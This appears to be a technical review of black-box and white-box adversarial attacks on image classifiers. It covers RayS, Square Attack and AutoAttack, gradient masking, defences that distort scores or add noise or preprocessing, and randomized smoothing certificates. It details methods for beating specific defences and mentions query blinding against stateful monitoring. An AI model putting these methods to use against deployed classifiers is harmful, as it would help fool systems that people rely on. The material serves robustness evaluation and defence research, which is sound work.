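RayS begins with every sign positive. It then flips the signs in one block of the image and checks whether the boundary is closer in the new direction. Suppose that the best radius so far is 0.04. The attack queries the image at distance 0.04 in the new direction, and if the model returns the original label, it drops that direction after a single query. If the model returns a different label, the boundary must be closer than 0.04, and a binary search finds it. Locating it to within 0.001 takes six more queries. Most flips don't help, so most cost only one query. (The check can miss a small misclassified region that the ray enters and leaves again before reaching 0.04.)

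RayS first tries flipping the signs of the whole image as one block, then of halves, quarters and so on. The large blocks bring most of the early progress, for the same reason that measuring whole blocks helps Bandits. Testing every block down to single pixel values on CIFAR-10 takes about 7,200 checks, plus the binary searches. With unlimited queries, RayS ends at a set of signs that no single flip can improve, though a better set may exist.

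On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS fooled the model on 99.8% of images, compared with 19.9% for HopSkipJump.

### Three defences that looked stronger than they were

Chen and Gu then ran RayS on five published CIFAR-10 defences, using 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. Two of the defences, standard adversarial training and TRADES, had already withstood many attacks. The other three were newer variants with higher reported scores. The table gives accuracy in percent. "PGD" used the cross-entropy loss, and "PGD, margin loss" used the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. Both ran for 100 steps. The last column comes from Croce and Hein, who tested the same five defences on the full test set at almost the same perturbation budget.

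| Defence | PGD | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 42.5 | 34.2 |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 44.5 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 46.9 | 36.5 |

RayS did slightly worse than PGD against the first two defences, as expected of an attack with so little information, but much better against the other three. Adversarial Interpolation, the most robust of the five under PGD, scored 28 points lower under RayS and dropped to third.

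Square Attack missed this, although it is also a black-box attack and gets more information from the model than RayS does. Its results are within 1 point of those from PGD with the margin loss on every model but one, where they differ by 1.2 points. Chen and Gu noticed that attacks with the same loss tend to get similar results, whether or not they use gradients. SignHunter, a query attack that uses cross-entropy, left Adversarial Interpolation with 73.6% accuracy, close to PGD's 75.3%. On this model, PGD agreed closely with SignHunter, and margin-loss PGD with Square Attack, but all four gave an accuracy about twice the true one.

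Their explanation is that a loss only approximates how close an image is to the decision boundary. A model can give the correct class the same probability on two altered images, and so the same cross-entropy, even if a rival class is almost level on the first image and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes on the second. The first image is much closer to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem because it compares distances to the boundary directly.

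AutoAttack's white-box attacks later found even more adversarial examples than RayS, mainly because they targeted each wrong class in turn. Croce and Hein's version of PGD with the DLR loss left the three newer defences with 48% to 49% accuracy without this targeting, and 36% to 38% with it. So the gradients contained the information needed to find these examples, but the earlier attacks had used them badly.

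### Average distance to the boundary

RayS gives a distance for every image, including those it can't fool within the budget. Chen and Gu average these distances over all $n$ test images and call the result the average decision boundary distance:

$$\text{ADBD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the smallest radius that the attack found for image $i$. Using $r_i$ avoids a problem with the usual average perturbation, which counts only adversarial examples within the budget and, for most attacks, is close to the budget regardless of the model.

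The label-only attack's distances were 0.040 for TRADES, 0.038 for adversarial training, 0.031 for Adversarial Interpolation, 0.030 for Feature Scattering and 0.029 for Sensible Adversarial Training. AutoAttack ranks the five in the same order, except that Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, which are only 0.2 points apart, switch places. The rank correlation with AutoAttack is 0.9 for the label-only attack and −0.6 for PGD, so for these five models a label-only attack predicted the result of a strong white-box test far better than a weak white-box test did. Five models is a very small sample, and Chen and Gu chose three of them because their claimed robustness was unusually high.

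RayS is less good as a measurement of robustness. Model accuracies under RayS are 4 to 10 points higher than under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues noted that scores on the public RayS leaderboard tend to be too high even compared with those in the original papers. The average distance also depends heavily on the attack. For the same adversarially trained network, it was 0.038 with RayS, 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.202 with Sign-OPT. Each figure is an upper bound on the average margin, so only the smallest is very useful.

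### Square Attack and why AutoAttack includes it

Square Attack is a form of random search. Its $\ell_\infty$ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by the full budget. It then tries random squares, again shifting each colour within a square up or down by the full budget. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels across on ImageNet, and shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 pixels.

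Square patches work well because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters, and a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels at random.

Each trial in Square Attack can move a pixel value by twice the budget. The attack therefore compares scores at points that are far apart, so it isn't affected by whether the slope between them is flat or jagged. This helped on an MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whose gradients mislead PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, the network kept 36.0% accuracy against PGD with 100 random restarts, but only 2.4% against a single run of Square Attack.

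Restarting a white-box attack from many points sometimes makes it about as strong as the black-box attack that beat it. On MNIST, networks trained with Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, two defences that keep a network's scores small or similar, kept 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy under a single run of PGD. With 10,000 restarts, PGD cut these to 4.1% and 5.0%, while Square Attack cut them to 6.1% and 2.6% without restarting. So when a black-box attack does better, the gradients may still be useful, but lead to an adversarial example from only a few starting points.

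Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack because it fails on different models from the other attacks. Each attack in the ensemble fails badly on some models, but only one has to work on each image. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 89.48%, while the DLR attack reduced it to zero. On another, by Xiao and colleagues, the best white-box attack reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

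*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) removed AutoAttack's parts one at a time. On three adversarially trained models, adding the black-box Square Attack at the end raised the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points and roughly doubled the number of passes through the network. On a fourth model, which relies on masked gradients, it raised the success rate from about 76% to 86%.

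### Rules for spotting a masked model

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, according to *MUTEN* (2021). They also gave researchers a list of warning signs. *Fluently Lying* (2026) describes the main one as transfer attacks doing better than white-box attacks. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines strongly advising researchers to include attacks that don't use gradients.

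Researchers still apply these checks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) confirms that its defence loses accuracy as the attack takes more steps, and that white-box attacks beat Square Attack. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the perturbation budget grows, and reach zero when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace the image with one from another class. On one of the ballot-reading networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a larger budget sometimes made the white-box attack less successful, which cannot happen if the attack works properly.

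Croce and colleagues take a stricter approach for the RobustBench leaderboard and exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. No standard attack gives reliable results on such models, so each would need its own attack. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and the maintainers then look for a better attack.

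A black-box win proves that the white-box test was weak, but a loss may only mean that the black-box attack was poor. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from random samples. It finds PGD stronger on every model type except one and concludes that the others are free of masking. But SPSA had only 16 samples per estimate for most models, and images in FashionMNIST, one of the datasets, have 784 values. By the linear formula, each estimate would capture about 2% of the gradient's squared length. An attack that weak could easily lose even to a failing PGD attack. *Fluently Lying* has a similar problem, since it cites the failure of transfer attacks as evidence against masking but didn't try query attacks. It does have other evidence, including that its white-box attacks got stronger with more steps.

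### When both kinds of attack fail

Masking can make the scores uninformative as well as the gradients. In the example with one input value, if the attacker sees probabilities instead of raw scores, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic until $\delta$ has covered about 91% of the distance to the boundary. Small steps from the original input therefore give a score-based attack no change to follow. One big jump still works when there is only one value to alter, but in a real image almost every random jump goes in the wrong direction. Some defences, such as the one in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), distort scores on purpose.

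On the MNIST network that Square Attack reduced to 2.4% accuracy, other query attacks were much weaker. SimBA, which tries one direction at a time, left 75.8% accuracy, and SignHunter left 94.9%. PGD left 36.0%, so a researcher who compared it only with SimBA or SignHunter would have concluded that there was no gradient masking.

Randomness in a model often hinders query attacks more than white-box ones. Croce and Hein tested a randomized ensemble of networks with 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was still 78.6% under Square Attack, even though they averaged 20 runs of the model for every decision, but fell to 48.8% under a white-box attack that averaged 20 gradients.

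Black-box and white-box attacks can both miss much of a model's weakness, as happened with a 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and classifies them at several layers of one network. It then combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer or class. Its gradients also looked like those of a robust model, because cat-like features appeared when an attack pushed a blank image towards "cat".

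In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255. Each row from the fourth on adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
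| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Using a copy with CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so a standard white-box test and a standard query test had both failed. The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a modified copy of the model and transferring the result, which worked better than attacking the model directly. This is the warning sign from 2018, but it appeared only because Zhang and colleagues knew which part of the defence to remove.

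They also used a test that doesn't need a better attack. It retrains only the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. A sound attack should succeed on every image, but this one succeeded on only 60%, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence that the model was robust.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own report was also wrong, because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save every adversarial image and check it with a separate program. This works because an image within the budget and its wrong label are enough to verify a successful attack.

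Some white-box tests of other recent defences used the wrong gradients, which made the defences look more robust than they were. Diffusion-based purification removes perturbations by adding noise to an image and then regenerating it with a generative model. *Auto-ART* reports that Kassis and colleagues found errors in how existing attack code computed gradients through this process.

### How far white-box estimates still fall

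A black-box attack could also win by a small margin without any masking, because the white-box attack stopped too early. The size of that margin depends on how much the accuracy estimate drops with more computing. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reduced accuracy further than earlier methods had on all of nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the steps. They used early successes to learn which starting points suited each model, and stopped attacking the images that seemed hardest to fool.

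Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, directly measured the effect of the amount of computation. They took a pool of white-box attacks that each look for the smallest successful perturbation, and combined the best result for each image into what they call the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they built combinations that need less. At each step, they gave more computation to the attack that brought the estimate closest to the frontier for the least extra computation. They counted forward and backward passes through the network, and compared totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

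On 13 defences not used to build the combinations, increasing the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.1 points in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 1.5 in $\ell_1$, a norm that adds up the changes to all the pixel values. AutoAttack was still slightly better on average in $\ell_\infty$. In $\ell_2$, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences, and on one ImageNet model they reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

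In $\ell_\infty$, where most research has been done, a black-box attack that beats a thorough white-box attack by several points is strong evidence of gradient masking. In $\ell_1$, a lead of one or two points could mean only that the white-box attack was given too little compute.

However, an estimate that has stopped falling may still be wrong. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and warn that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. In Chen and Gu's results, for example, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation only from 75.6% to 75.3%, but AutoAttack later lowered it to 36.5%.

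## Can a defence raise the query count and leave the model as fragile as before?

A defence can raise the query count and leave the model as fragile as before. The simplest way is to alter the scores that the model returns while keeping the same class on top. Every input keeps its label, so the decision boundary and the margins don't change, and every adversarial example still works. An attacker who holds the weights can remove the altering step and attack the network underneath. Only score-based attackers need more queries, because they use the scores to guide their search.

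A defence that alters only the scores can't protect a model better than withholding them altogether. An attacker can always ignore the scores and run a decision-based attack, which needs as many queries as it would against the undefended model.

Other defences add random noise, or resize or compress each image before classifying it. These defences can change some labels, so they may move the decision boundary as well as hide it. They too can make an attack look far more difficult than it is.

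### Scores that point the wrong way

Square Attack and similar methods keep a change to the image only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed a defence, AAA, that makes this lead appear to grow as the image approaches the boundary. It works on the logits, which are the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. AAA divides the possible leads into intervals of width 6 and reverses the order within each one:

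$$\text{reported lead} = 2c - \text{true lead}$$

where $c$ is the middle of the interval. Between 0 and 6, for example, a true lead of 5 becomes a reported lead of 1, and a true lead of 1 becomes 5. An attacker who makes real progress sees the lead rise and undoes the change. Changes that move the image away from the boundary look like progress. The attack advances only if a single change is large enough to jump into a lower interval or across the boundary.

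For each query, AAA runs 100 steps of optimization to find logits with the desired lead. The same optimization adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy, so ordinary users get slightly better confidence scores. AAA adds about 14% to computing time.

After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network defended with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy. An adversarially trained network kept 67.44%, and the undefended network kept 0.09%. The true robust accuracy of the network with AAA is still about 0.1% at most, because it gives practically the same labels as the undefended network, so the images that fooled the undefended network also fool it.

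Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve robustness to white-box attacks. They write that it also has a negligible effect on the decision boundary, so it doesn't stop transfer or decision-based attacks either. They warn that AAA would raise a model's AutoAttack score "in an undesirable manner". Running AutoAttack on the altered scores would measure how well AAA misleads the attack rather than how robust the model is, much as happens when gradients are masked inside a model.

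An attacker who knows about the reversal can search in the opposite direction. After 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. In response, Chen and colleagues made a second version in which the reported lead follows a sine wave around the true one. This version kept about 76% accuracy whether the attacker searched in the opposite direction or in both directions.

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) then bypassed the sine version with their Pendulum attack. It follows the reported lead downwards until it fails to improve several times in a row, then climbs until it gets stuck again and turns back. This gets it over the false hills between the image and the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%.

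The successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for ordinary Square Attack on the undefended network. The sine version therefore made successful attacks take about 26 times as many queries, without making the network more robust.

### Scores rescaled at random

The defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose is simpler. For every query, it draws a random positive number $m$ and multiplies all the logits by it. The order of the classes can't change, so accuracy stays exactly the same. For any two classes $i$ and $j$, the ratio of their probabilities becomes

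$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

If a model gives two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%, an $m$ of 0.5 changes them to about 60% and 40%, and an $m$ of 10 to 99.98% and 0.02%. The attacker can't tell whether a change in the gap between the two probabilities comes from the image or from $m$.

Methods that store their best result so far are hurt most. Suppose that the attacker compares logits and that $m$ is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1,000. After 100 queries, the smallest $m$ is typically about 10, so the lowest recorded lead is very low. A new change that truly halves the lead beats that record only if its own $m$ is below 20, which has about a 2% chance of happening. A useless change has about a 1% chance of beating the record, so the search is now close to random.

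The results below show how Square Attack performed against several defences of the same ResNet-18, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Success rate (%) | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 115 |
| Small noise on the input | 89.8 | 310 |
| Noise on internal features | 70.9 | 668 |
| Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 59.9 | 735 |
| AAA, sine version | 45.8 | 115 |
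| Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1 | 92 |

The defence with the lowest success rate also has the lowest mean number of queries, because the attack either succeeds early or gets stuck.

Dashtbani and colleagues report that their defence improves robustness to Square Attack by up to 80%. In their main tests, Square's success rate fell most on a VGG-16 network, from 100% to about 22%. The defence helps less at larger perturbation budgets, because a single large change is then more likely to cross the decision boundary. On the ResNet-18, doubling the budget to 0.1 raised Square's success rate against wide scaling from 43% to 85%.

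They also found that raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 added less than two percentage points to Square Attack's success rate against wide scaling. They take this as a sign of robustness rather than delay, but it shows only that Square Attack had stopped making progress. The adversarial examples all still existed, and the paper states that the defence "is not effective against decision-based attacks".

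On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, wide random scaling cut the Square attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%. Under the same limits, the label-only attack RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50. Random scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so RayS should do just as well against the defended network.

A score-based attacker may not need to switch, because multiplying every score by $m$ leaves AutoAttack's DLR loss unchanged. If the service returns scaled logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume, an attacker could compute that loss from a single reply and remove the randomness completely. If it returns probabilities, the attacker would have to take logarithms first, and a large $m$ could make the smaller probabilities round to zero. The paper's adaptive attack instead removes $m$ by averaging repeated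 replies, which takes many more queries.

### A fixed disguise

Averaging doesn't work against a defence that gives the same false answer every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that relies on this. Let $f$ be the model's true lead and $\tilde{f}$ the lead that the attacker would calculate from the returned probabilities. The defence looks for probabilities that minimize

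$$\langle \nabla f(x), \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rangle$$

while keeping the same top class and limiting the total change to the probabilities. The product is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. Solving this requires the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input, and inference takes about 15% longer. The returned probabilities also stray further from the true ones than with the other defences. The average total change on ImageNet was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA.

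With at most 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against Gradient Confusion, 43.4% against AAA and 47.3% against random scaling. AAA did better than Gradient Confusion on an ImageNet vision transformer, where the attack succeeded on 26.7% of images against AAA and 33.8% against Gradient Confusion.

According to the paper, attackers follow a direction that is persistently wrong. It proves that if the true and apparent gradients are at an angle $\theta$, a random search makes the wrong decision with a probability of at least $\theta/180°$, minus a correction that shrinks with the step size. But the average angle on ten CIFAR-10 images was only 25° to 28°, which guarantees errors in about 15% of decisions. In the linear formula, following a direction that is 28° off multiplies the number of queries by $1/\cos^2 28°$, or about 1.3. That is far too little to explain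 the fall in success from 99% to 31%, so most of the fall must have another cause. The defence solves a separate optimization problem for each query, so the scores may jump between neighbouring images and trap a search that keeps its best result.

The evidence that Gradient Confusion resists adaptive attackers is also weaker than it looks. On the vision transformer, the paper tried Pendulum and an attack that averages ten replies. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of images against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. The paper presents 30.1% as the worst case for Gradient Confusion, but ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on the same network in the $\ell_\infty$ tests. Averaging identical replies wastes queries, and Pendulum was designed for AAA's sine wave. Neither attack was redesigned for Gradient Confusion, so the 30.1% is little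 evidence of what an attacker who understood the defence could do.

### Why a little noise is enough

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that query attacks assume each output belongs to exactly the input they sent. Adding random noise to the input before classification breaks this assumption. In the paper's tests, noise with little effect on accuracy disrupted most of the eight attacks.

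Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 0.55, but with the linear classifier, nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. It changes the score as much as moving the image about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary, so if the margin is 0.25, the label will almost never change.

The attacker is trying to detect a much smaller change, because a step of length 0.1 in a random direction typically moves the image only $0.1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.0018, towards or away from the boundary. The attacker measures this change by comparing two replies, each with its own noise. The combined noise is 0.014, almost eight times the signal, so one comparison gives the right answer only about 55% of the time.

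Averaging $k$ replies to the same input cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ but takes $k$ times as many queries. With 64 replies, the noise falls by a factor of 8, to roughly the size of the signal, and the attacker judges a direction correctly about 85% of the time. An attack that tests 100 directions would then take about 6,400 queries instead of 100. Halving the remaining noise would take four times as many queries.

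Larger steps need fewer queries. With a step of 0.5, the noise is only 1.6 times the signal, and averaging two or three replies reduces it to about the size of the signal. A curved boundary limits how large the step can be, because the score eventually stops changing in proportion to it. Attacks that combine many directions also average out some of the noise without repeating any query. Against the ResNet-18 with this much input noise, NES still succeeded on 96% of images and took about 50% more queries, while the success rate of Bandits fell from 100% to 47%.

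Noise on the network's internal features works in much the same way, since it also shifts the score randomly. Both kinds of noise reduce accuracy, in this case by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack. The table gives the success rate in percent.

| Replies averaged | Input noise | Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 36 |
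| 5 | 77 | 41 |
| 10 | 83 | 43 |
| 25 | 97 | 76 |
| 50 | 93 | 70 |
| 100 | 84 | 73 |

The last three rows come from a separate run with half as many images, so the jump between 10 and 25 replies may be partly an artefact. But an attacker who averages 25 replies defeats the noise defence almost completely and fools the randomly scaled network on three-quarters of images. With more averaging, the attack on the noisy network succeeded less often, probably because too few steps fit within the query limit.

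The most striking case of noise resisting queries is Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), which adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. These are the accuracies that Dong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, next to those of the adversarially trained TRADES model:

| Attack | RSE (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| NES | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| SPSA | 78.7 | 64.9 |
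| $\mathcal{N}$ATTACK | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| BIM (white-box) | 23.5 | 56.8 |

RSE appears about 13 points more robust than the other model under NES and SPSA, but it is 33 points less robust under the white-box attack, which averages gradients over the noise. $\mathcal{N}$ATTACK already ranks the two models correctly, although it misses about half of RSE's weakness.

RSE also resisted decision-based attacks. Unlike altered scores, noise inside the model can flip labels near the boundary, and a label-only attack does most of its work there. Its binary searches get contradictory answers. Noise therefore protects against more kinds of query attack than rescaling does. (A majority vote over many noisy copies is a different matter, since it can yield a certificate.)

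### Boundaries moved by preprocessing

Most image classifiers resize or crop a picture before the network receives it. If $t$ is this preprocessing step and $f$ the network, the attacker is attacking $f(t(x))$, whose boundary lies in the space of submitted images. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that preprocessing made decision-based attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 up to seven times less effective, measured by perturbation size.

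They then tested an attacker who knows $t$. For cropping and resizing, the attacker works on images at the network's input size, then finds the smallest change to the original picture that produces the same result. For rounding and compression, the attacker favours directions that survive the preprocessing. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ perturbation that HopSkipJump reached, which was 3.6 for the network alone.

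| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Nearest-pixel resizing is the clearest case of a defence that raises the query count without making the model more robust. It discards all but about one pixel in 21. The margin doesn't change, because the best perturbation alters only the pixels that survive. But an attacker unaware of the resizing spreads each perturbation over 21 times as many values. In the linear formula, the perturbation reached with a fixed number of queries grows with the square root of the number of values, so the formula predicts a 4.6-fold increase. Sitawarin and colleagues measured increases of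 4.3 to 4.8 times across the seven attacks they tried. For cropping, the formula predicts an increase of 14%, and they measured 8% to 16%.

The formula also implies that the unaware attack could make up for the resizing with 21 times as many queries. In practice, it never did so, because its perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries.

Bilinear resizing moves the boundary. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of several pixels in the large one, so the attacker has to alter all of those pixels to change the average efficiently. This probably explains most of the difference between 6.0 and 3.6.

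JPEG compression makes the model look about 2.6 times as robust as the bare network to an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, but the model is less than half as robust as the bare network against one who does. Compression rounds values, so a tiny change to the image can move a value near a rounding threshold by a full step.

Only neural compression, in which one network encodes the image and another rebuilds it, remains hard to attack for an attacker who knows about it. Even so, 15.8 is only an upper bound on the margin, and the attack assumes that processing an image twice gives the same result as processing it once, which is not true of this kind of compression.

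An attacker needs few queries to find out which preprocessing a service uses. They first take about 40 queries to find two images that differ by the smallest possible step in a single pixel but get different labels. They then guess a preprocessing method and alter both images in ways that method would erase. If a label changes, the guess was wrong. On models hosted on Hugging Face, identifying a common resizing method took about 49 queries on average, a crop 52, and JPEG compression 70. An unusual resizing method took 632. The attacker only has to do this once and can then use the answer for every image.

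In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) designed a black-box attack that accounts for the scaling step and found that most existing scaling defences were ineffective against it.

### What the extra cost is worth

Chen and colleagues defend AAA on practical grounds. A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights secret, so an attacker gets only what a paying user gets. The company can't easily withhold the scores, because users need to know when the model is unsure. Score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, whereas decision-based ones need thousands. If a provider charges for each query or limits their number, a defence that forces attackers to switch to decision-based attacks makes every adversarial image far more expensive or harder to obtain. Attackers also need queries and effort to discover which defence is in place.

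More queries also give the provider more chances to notice the attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* describes a defence that stores past queries and looks for sequences that seem intended to build an adversarial example. The paper also introduces query blinding, a class of attacks meant to evade such monitoring.

This protection depends on the attacker using the expected method. If the weights leak, the attacker can discard the wrapper, and an ordinary network then has almost no robust accuracy left. Even without a leak, decision-based attacks get around altered scores by using only labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) already listed resistance to simple defences among the advantages of this approach. Attackers can also use substitute models. QueryNet, which trains its own copies of the target from the replies, reduced the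 accuracy of the network with AAA to 49.6% after 2,500 queries, compared with 80.6% under Square Attack.

The reply is strongest against using such a defence alone. When Chen and colleagues added AAA to an adversarially trained network, its accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack rose from 67.4% to 80.1%. AAA achieved about the same accuracy on the ordinary network, so the two networks look alike in the query test. But if the weights leaked, only the adversarially trained network would still have wide margins to protect it.

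## Does a certified guarantee predict how many queries an attack needs?

A certificate holds even if the model's weights leak, because it is a proof about the model that covers every attack. If an image has a certified radius $R$, no number of queries can find an adversarial example closer than $R$. Beyond $R$, the certificate doesn't indicate how many queries an attack needs. It shows only that the nearest adversarial example is at least $R$ away, and the actual distance could be just above $R$ or many times larger.

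Suppose two linear models both have a certified radius of 0.3 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the first has a margin of 0.31 and the second has a margin of 0.6. If the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, the linear formula gives about 1,180 queries for the first model, while the attack on the second never succeeds.

Even a certificate that equals the margin wouldn't determine how many queries an attack needs. In Głuch and Urbanke's nearest-neighbour example, the attacker needs more queries when the segments are longer, but the typical margins don't change, so exact certificates wouldn't either. The number also depends on luck, since a good first guess outside the certified radius can succeed with a single query.

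### How randomized smoothing gives a radius

Most of the evidence concerns randomized smoothing, which in 2019 was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image $x$, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, asks $f$ for a label, and repeats this many times. The label with the most votes wins:

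$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, $g$ returns the same class for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.32. With the same $\sigma$, $R$ is 0.58 for $p = 0.99$ and zero for $p = 0.5$.

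Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The proof shows that, among all classifiers that give the winning class a share $p$ of the original cloud, this share falls fastest when the boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. With that boundary, the share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the example, the winning class still has about 68% of the votes after a move of 0.2, and falls to half at 0.32. Because the formula covers the worst case, the guarantee needs no assumption about $f$.

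For a linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change any labels and $R$ equals the margin exactly. The linear formula then gives a typical number of queries directly from the certificate. For a neural network, the vote share doesn't determine the shape of the boundary, so the margin can be much larger than $R$.

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on noisy images. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images and provably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma = 1$, it was right on 44% and provably right within a radius of 3 on 12%.

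### The certificate itself comes from label queries

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, with 99.9% confidence. Their procedure needs only labels from $f$, the same information that a decision-based attacker gets.

The number of votes limits the radius. Even if all $n$ votes agree, the defender can conclude only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For $\sigma = 0.25$, that gives these largest possible radii:

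| Votes, all for the same class | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Using a thousand times as many votes increases the largest certifiable radius by a factor of only 2.5. The guarantee also assumes that the noise is truly Gaussian, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) studies attacks on the random-number generator that supplies it.

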